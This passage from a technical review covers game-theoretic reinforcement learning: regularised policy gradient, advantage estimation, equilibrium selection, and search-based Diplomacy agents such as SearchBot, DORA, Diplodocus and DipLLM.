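| Hidden-move Hex, where a blocked move loses the turn | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0012 |
| Hidden-move tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0016 |
| Hidden-move tic-tac-toe, where a blocked move loses the turn | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |

In the remaining version of Hex, where a blocked player tries another cell, the first player can always win without randomising, so the game tests little of what makes hidden information hard. It was also the only game in which PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium.

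Rudolph and colleagues do not call the hypothesis established. Four of their five games are similar. They tested the original NFSP and PSRO, although dozens of later variants exist, and more training steps might have changed the ranking of the methods. They published every run and setting because they had tuned the methods they expected to lose.

The study does not test general-sum games, where the choice among equilibria affects what players earn. Its main practical lesson could be harmful in those games, because a large entropy bonus can remove the better equilibrium of the Stag Hunt.

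### Moving the reference policy

A strong pull towards uniform play keeps learning stable but leaves the policy exploitable, while a weak pull may not stop the cycling. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pull strong but directs it towards a reference policy, which stays fixed for many updates and is then replaced by the policy the players have reached.

In the version of rock-paper-scissors where rock wins pay 2, with α = 0.2 throughout, the first three rounds go as follows:

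| Reference | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform policy | 0.289 | 0.487 | 0.224 | 0.065 |
| Result of round 1 | 0.249 | 0.511 | 0.240 | 0.013 |
| Result of round 2 | 0.247 | 0.502 | 0.250 | 0.008 |

The error shrinks because the pull toward the reference is zero at an equilibrium that is also the reference. No player gains by moving from that point, so the policy stays there. Yu and colleagues prove that each round brings the policy strictly closer to equilibrium, measured by a divergence like KL, and that the sequence converges to an equilibrium.

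They prove this for an idealised method, though, and state plainly that NashPG itself has no convergence guarantee. The proof differs from the practical algorithm in three ways:

- It assumes an equilibrium in which every strategy has a positive probability. In poker some strategies are never worth playing, such as folding the best possible hand.
- It measures the distance to the reference over complete plans for the whole game, and there are far too many of these to list. NashPG adds up the divergence at each decision instead, weighted by how often play reaches it, which depends on both players' current policies.
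- It assumes that each round runs until the policies settle, whereas NashPG stops after a fixed number of updates.

NashPG never diverged in experiments on seven games. Where exploitability could be computed exactly, NashPG did as well as or better than magnetic mirror descent, R-NaD, NFSP and PSRO. In the three largest games, Yu and colleagues could only estimate a lower bound on exploitability, by training an opponent against each policy, so they also played the methods against each other. NashPG beat magnetic mirror descent by 0.111 ± 0.023 per game in heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, but in Liar's Dice and Battleship the difference was within one standard deviation of zero. The evidence for moving the reference is therefore weaker in large games than in small ones.

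An ablation also helps explain why R-NaD did poorly in Rudolph and colleagues' study. R-NaD resets its reference policy in much the same way as NashPG. Replacing its update rule with PPO closed most of the gap to NashPG in the larger games, though it sometimes hurt performance in the smallest ones. Much of the difference therefore came from the update rule rather than the equilibrium method.

The reference can also move continuously. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) pulls PPO's policy network towards a network whose weights are a moving average of the policy's past weights. This is meant to avoid the effort that an entropy bonus wastes on bad actions by encouraging every action equally.

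They tested this on a biased rock-paper-scissors game in which a player has to walk across a grid to the square for its chosen move, and forfeits if it fails to arrive. Most sequences of steps end in a forfeit, so with a strong entropy bonus the policy kept forfeiting. By the time the bonus had faded enough for the policy to stop forfeiting, the bonus was too weak to make it mix its moves, and the policy settled on playing nearly the same move every time. PPO with the moving average converged within 2 million steps, while PPO with a linearly fading bonus made no progress for about 7 million steps. In the ordinary version, without the grid, the methods ended up about equal.

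### Why the usual advantage estimate misleads

Random play at equilibrium also adds noise to PPO's learning signal. In practice PPO almost always uses generalized advantage estimation instead of the one-step advantage estimate from the opening section. This method adds to the current move's one-step estimate those of all later moves, each weighted λ times as much as the one before. With λ around 0.95, the actual outcome of the game can correct errors in the critic.

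Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with an example based on matching pennies. Player 1 picks heads or tails, player 2 then picks without seeing the choice, and player 1 wins 1 if they match and loses 1 otherwise. Player 2 picks by tossing a coin, so heads and tails are both worth 0 to player 1, and the true advantage of heads is 0. A perfect critic also predicts 0 after player 1 picks heads. But player 2's move then makes the result +1 or −1, and GAE with λ = 0.95 adds 0.95 times this prediction error to player 1's advantage estimate. So even with a perfect critic, the estimate is always +0.95 or −0.95, though it averages to the correct value of 0.

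Most of this noise fades in single-agent learning as the policy becomes more certain, but it remains in these games because the equilibrium strategies are random.

Fan and Farina train a critic that values each action in each full state of the game, including the hidden cards. The later terms then compare the outcome with the value of the action taken. In the example, the critic already values tails after heads at −1, so the outcome matches that value and the estimate is exactly 0. They prove that, if the new critic is accurate enough, this estimate has a smaller average error than the usual one, even when the usual one has a perfect critic. The method, variance-reduced policy optimization (VRPO), keeps PPO's clipping and a pull towards uniform play.

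In three of the games Rudolph and colleagues used, VRPO's exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of independent PPO, MAPPO, magnetic mirror descent and phasic policy gradient, for about 5% more computation. Each result covers five seeds. All four baselines are policy gradient methods, so the comparison is evidence about how to improve PPO but doesn't show how PPO compares with CFR. VRPO changes how noisy the updates are, but it has no mechanism for steering learners to a better equilibrium when a game's equilibria differ in quality.

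VRPO also beat PerfectDou, the previous best program for the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, by 0.152 points per deal over 100,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.004. Dou Dizhu has three players, two of them on the same team, so the guarantees for two-player games don't apply. In heads-up no-limit hold'em, VRPO won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand against Slumbot, a strong program built with CFR. Fan and Farina do not consider this margin decisive, but VRPO did not search during play.

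VRPO must sum over all available actions at every step, which rules out continuous actions for now. In Dou Dizhu, a single turn can offer 27,472 possible plays, so the VRPO experiments split each turn into smaller choices with at most 35 options each.

### Results in games too large to measure

Nobody can compute exploitability for the largest games, so the main evidence is how programs do against strong humans. Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier efforts cost millions and played worse than the best humans.

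Ataraxos trains by policy-gradient self-play with strong regularisation and large updates at first, then reduces both together. This follows the rule from rock-paper-scissors that larger updates need stronger regularisation. It also searches during play by guessing the opponent's hidden pieces with a trained network, playing out candidate moves, and making one more policy update for the current decision. The match therefore does not show how strong the policy would be without search.

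*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) shows that plain policy-gradient self-play can reach superhuman play in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The agent trained for seven days on four GPUs and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. As in EMAgnet, a moving average of the network's weights consistently played better than the latest weights.

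The match gave Niemeijer three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, which he knew would not adapt to him. Even so, beating particular humans does not show that a strategy has low exploitability, meaning that even a best-responding opponent could win little against it.

### Which equilibrium the solvers find

Two-player zero-sum games can have many equilibria, and different solvers choose different ones. One example is matching pennies with a third option for player 1 that always pays 0. In equilibrium, player 1 can use that option with any probability, provided it plays heads and tails equally often the rest of the time.

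In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) ran several solvers on six small games whose equilibria are known exactly. Most solvers agreed when the set of equilibria was symmetric. When it was asymmetric, R-NaD reached the most random equilibrium, or one very close to it, while CFR+ reached a less random one. In 180 randomly generated games, R-NaD always found the most random equilibrium when it started from uniform play. CFR+ converged in 162 of those games, usually to a less random equilibrium. More iterations moved CFR+ further from the most random equilibrium, so the difference is not just due to slow convergence.

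Which equilibrium an algorithm finds matters only against opponents who make mistakes, and the effect is small. In Kuhn poker, R-NaD's equilibrium strategy bluffs 18% of the time and CFR+'s bluffs 7% of the time. R-NaD's strategy earned more against every flawed opponent tested, but by at most 0.02 per game. In two of the matrix games, CFR+'s equilibrium did better against 17 of 25 flawed opponents.

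The equilibrium R-NaD reaches also depends on its initial reference policy. In Kuhn poker, changing that policy moved the bluffing rate between 8% and 18%, though the result was always an exact equilibrium.

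## Diplomacy: equilibrium search with seven players

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can safely use a strategy from one equilibrium against an opponent using a strategy from another. This is not guaranteed in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game set in early twentieth-century Europe. Each player commands one power, and 34 of the map's 75 provinces are supply centres. Players with more centres can field more armies and fleets, and a player wins by holding 18.

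Each turn, all players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army over water, or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support to succeed. According to *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020), the game is designed so that no player can win without help from others. Most research uses the "no-press" version, in which players cannot exchange messages and can signal only through their moves.

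When a game ends in a draw, a common rule gives player i the score C²ᵢ / ΣC²ⱼ, where Cᵢ is the number of supply centres player i holds. The seven scores add up to 1, so equally good players average 14.3%. The game is therefore zero-sum as a whole, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five.

### Two allies and one province

Suppose a French and an English army both stand next to a province that a German army is holding. If one attacks and the other supports it, they take the province. If both attack separately, both fail, and if both support, nobody moves. The payoffs below are made-up final scores in percent, with France's first:

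| | England: Attack | England: Support |
|---|---|---|
| **France: Attack** | 14, 14 | 18, 16 |
| **France: Support** | 16, 18 | 14, 14 |

Both cells in which one attacks and the other supports are equilibria. But if France and England each follow the equilibrium in which their own country attacks, neither takes the province and each gets 14. A real game has many such choices, and a support order has no effect unless it matches the supported order exactly.

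### Searching one turn ahead

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, built an agent called SearchBot that computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn before every move. It starts from a "blueprint", a network trained to imitate the players in 46,148 online games. A player has about 26 legal orders per unit, so the combinations are far too many to list. SearchBot works as follows:

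1. For each of the seven players, take the combinations of orders that the blueprint considers most likely, usually five for every unit the player has.
2. To value a joint choice, simulate the turn, let the blueprint play all seven powers for another two or three turns of movement, and have the network predict the final scores.
3. Run regret matching on this reduced game for 256 to 4,096 iterations.
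4. Play SearchBot's own part of the result.

With 50 candidates per player, the full payoff table would have about 780 billion entries. Gray and colleagues avoid computing it by sampling. In each iteration, every player draws one candidate from its current policy, then calculates what each of its 50 candidates would have earned against the others' draws. This takes 350 payoff calculations across the seven players. Each player then updates its regrets as in CFR, and in the next iteration plays candidates in proportion to their positive regrets.

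In the example, both players start at 50–50. Suppose France draws Attack and England draws Support. Against Support, Attack earns France 18 and Support earns it 14, an average of 16, so France's regrets are +2 for Attack and −2 for Support. Against Attack, Attack earns England 14 and Support earns it 16, an average of 15, so England's regrets are −1 for Attack and +1 for Support. Each player now has only one order with positive regret, so from the second iteration on France always attacks and England always supports.

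If the first draws had been the other way round, the search would have settled on the other equilibrium, so France and England could easily reach different answers if each ran it separately. Gray and colleagues tested for this by averaging the policies from independent runs, and the averages were about as close to equilibrium as the individual results. A likely reason is that the human data had already settled most such choices. If people nearly always let France attack in this position, England's attack is never on the candidate list, and only one equilibrium is left.

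### SearchBot's results

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website and achieved an average score of 26.6% ± 3.2%, ranking 17th of 901 players. The table below gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) trained the imitation network DipNet on more than 150,000 human games, then improved a copy through self-play with an actor-critic method, a form of policy gradient.

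| Lone agent | Against six blueprints | Against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 11.6% | 0.7% |
| DipNet after policy-gradient self-play | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| Blueprint | – | 0.9% |
| Best response to the blueprint | 69.3% | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 52.7% | – |

The best-response agent also looks one turn ahead, but it assumes that everyone else will play like the blueprint. It beat SearchBot when the others did play that way and lost when they searched too.

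Two of the strongest human players then played 35 games against six copies of each bot. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the blueprint and 5.7% against SearchBot. SearchBot still has weaknesses that a learner could probably find with enough training. It was too slow to train against, so Gray and colleagues trained an exploiter against a fast imitation of it, and the exploiter scored at least 42%. An exploiter scored at least 54% against the blueprint.

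### Learning without human data

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent, DORA, without human games. DORA starts with random networks and learns by playing itself. On every turn it draws candidate actions from a proposal network and finds an approximate equilibrium among them by regret matching. It then trains the proposal network to imitate that equilibrium and a value network to predict its payoff. This is close to Nash-Q, the early method from the opening section, with networks in place of tables.

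The candidate list becomes the weak point, because the search can only choose orders that are on it. In one position, only two of Austria's possible combinations of orders push back a French unit, and a random choice finds one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore adds candidates with a method based on double oracle. It changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in good combinations it already has, and keeps a change if it scores higher against the current equilibrium.

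DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules. Top players of this version could practise against DORA as much as they liked before 26 official games. DORA won all 13 of its games as Austria and averaged 78% overall after a correction for luck. But an agent trained to exploit a fixed copy of DORA beat it 90.5% of the time, so DORA's play, though superhuman, was still far from an equilibrium.

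### When equilibria do not fit together

With seven players, DORA did much less well when it was the only agent of its kind in the game. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained an agent with the same kind of search, but started it from networks trained on human games.

| Lone agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
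| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

The human-started agent is better than SearchBot, since it wins far more than its share against six SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot gets almost nothing against six human-started agents. A difference in skill can't explain why DORA and the human-started agent both do very badly when one copy plays six of the other. Two DORA runs that differed only in their random seed had the same problem. One copy of the first scored 7.5% against six of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% against six of the first.

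Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play settles on different equilibria depending on where it starts, and that an agent that has learned one equilibrium does badly among players that have learned another. In the example above, a France that always expects English support would be playing beside an England that expects French support. The scores show that the agents' ways of playing are incompatible, but not that each group has reached an exact equilibrium, and DORA's exploitability in the two-player game is a reason to doubt that it has.

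Starting from human play did not fully solve the problem either. For the best agent that started this way, the researchers kept the proposal network fixed during training games and stopped training early. When both networks kept learning, the agent's play drifted away from human play.

### Pulling the search towards human play

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, keep the human model in the search throughout. They build on an earlier method, piKL, in which each player maximises

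expected score − λ · KL(π, τ)

where π is the player's policy, τ is a network that imitates people, and λ sets the strength of the pull. Magnetic mirror descent has a term of the same form, but its reference policy is usually uniform play. For a fixed λ, the search settles where each action's probability is proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ), with Q(a) the action's expected score against the others.

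Suppose that people playing France attack in the example position 90% of the time, and people playing England support 90% of the time. With λ = 1 and scores in percentage points, only one resting point remains, in which France attacks 99.8% of the time and England supports 98.5% of the time. The opposite convention, in which France usually supports and England usually attacks, is no longer stable. Even if England were certain to attack, the penalty for departing from human play would keep France attacking 55% of the time. Attacking would then earn England slightly more than supporting (15.8 against 15.1), but England's own penalty outweighs that difference, so England would go back to supporting about 82% of the time. With λ = 0.5 the penalty is too weak to rule out the opposite convention, which survives as a second resting point. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) lists choosing among equilibria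 as one of the standard uses of such penalties in game theory.

With a single λ, a high value makes the agent copy human mistakes and a low value makes it model the other players poorly. Bakhtin and colleagues let each simulated player draw its λ at random in every iteration, from values between 0.0001 and 0.1 on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. The agent plays with λ = 0.0001 on every turn but the first. It expects others to follow human conventions to varying degrees, and follows them itself mostly when that raises its expected score.

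They used this search both in self-play training and during games, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. Its two versions differ in the strength of the pull during training. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had one bot and six people, who did not know which player was the bot. Four bots played 50 games each:

| Agent | Score among other bots | Score among people | Rank of 43 |
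|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger pull | 28% | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker pull | 29% | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| Best response to the imitation model | 18% | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers players with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents. Its margins of error are wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues say it does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or clearly separate it from the best-response agent. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, and the main difference between their methods is the pull towards human play. Three experts judged the games without knowing which bot was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

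Diplodocus still made some unfamiliar moves despite the pull toward human play. An expert quoted in *AI Finds A Way* describes a game in which it moved into an Austrian home centre early, which players usually read as an act of war, and finished in an extremely strong position.

### Language models as Diplomacy players

Meta's researchers, who built all these search agents, also built Cicero (2022) for the full game, in which players exchange messages. Cicero combined a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with the same kind of human-anchored planning. According to a later analysis cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Cicero succeeded mainly because of its strategy rather than its communication.

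A newer approach, *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025), uses search in training but not in play. Xu and colleagues had DipNet play games, ran piKL on the positions to estimate the value of each player's orders, and fine-tuned a language model towards the policy that piKL's formula gives. The model chooses orders one unit at a time, seeing those it has already written. They prove that these separate choices can exactly reproduce the search's policy over whole combinations of orders.

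Splitting each turn's decision into orders for one unit at a time was essential. Against six DipNets, the model averaged 0.8% with fine-tuning alone, 9.9% with the split alone, and 29.4% with both. In games without messages among a mixed group of bots that did not search during play, DipLLM averaged 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%. DipLLM used an estimated 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. It also won more than a one-in-seven share against six copies of Cicero that did search, and took 10–20% as long per turn.

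DipLLM still learned from an equilibrium search anchored to a network that imitates people, and it played only against bots. Xu and colleagues prove that their target leads to an approximate equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and suggest that such results carry over to games with more players. DORA is a counterexample, since its method was superhuman in the two-player game but mediocre against people in the seven-player game.

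Researchers have also returned to policy gradient for Diplomacy. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses two GRPO runs that trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on the version with messages. The reward was mostly supply centres gained, plus a small bonus for each message, and nothing kept the model close to its starting behaviour. One run improved the model's play and the other didn't. Training cost about $30,000. The paper studies how behaviour changes during training, so it gives little evidence of how the model would fare against Cicero or people.

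Language models can also play Diplomacy without being trained on the game. In the published version of *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026), many off-the-shelf models played the full game. The larger ones did best, but the smaller ones played adequately.

### What search adds to policy gradient

Search helps most with orders that work only in exact combinations. A policy-gradient learner must happen to play the matching orders for a supported attack before it can learn that the attack works. SearchBot compares candidate orders against simulated replies before playing any of them. Bakhtin and colleagues made a fairly direct comparison by training two exploiters against DORA in the two-player game. An actor-critic exploiter beat DORA 77.0% of the time, while one that used DORA's own search and learning method, modified to seek a best response, beat it 90.5% of the time.

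The evidence from the seven-player game is less clear. Policy-gradient self-play did not help DipNet against the blueprint, but that experiment used a 2019 network and an older algorithm. Rudolph and colleagues' results in poker-like games show that a poorly tuned baseline can make policy gradient look weaker than it is. Search also needs an exact simulator of the game and can be slow, with SearchBot taking between 2 and 20 minutes per turn.

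Equilibrium search beat top players at France against Austria without human games, and *PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies it with self-play training to competitive Pokémon, another game in which two players move at once. With seven players, human games show which of many equilibria the other players expect, which the search cannot compute. Every equilibrium passes the search's test equally well, so more computing power would not have helped either DORA run predict what the other would do. For a game that people have never played, there are no human games to guide the search, and separately trained agents would have to find a common convention some other way.
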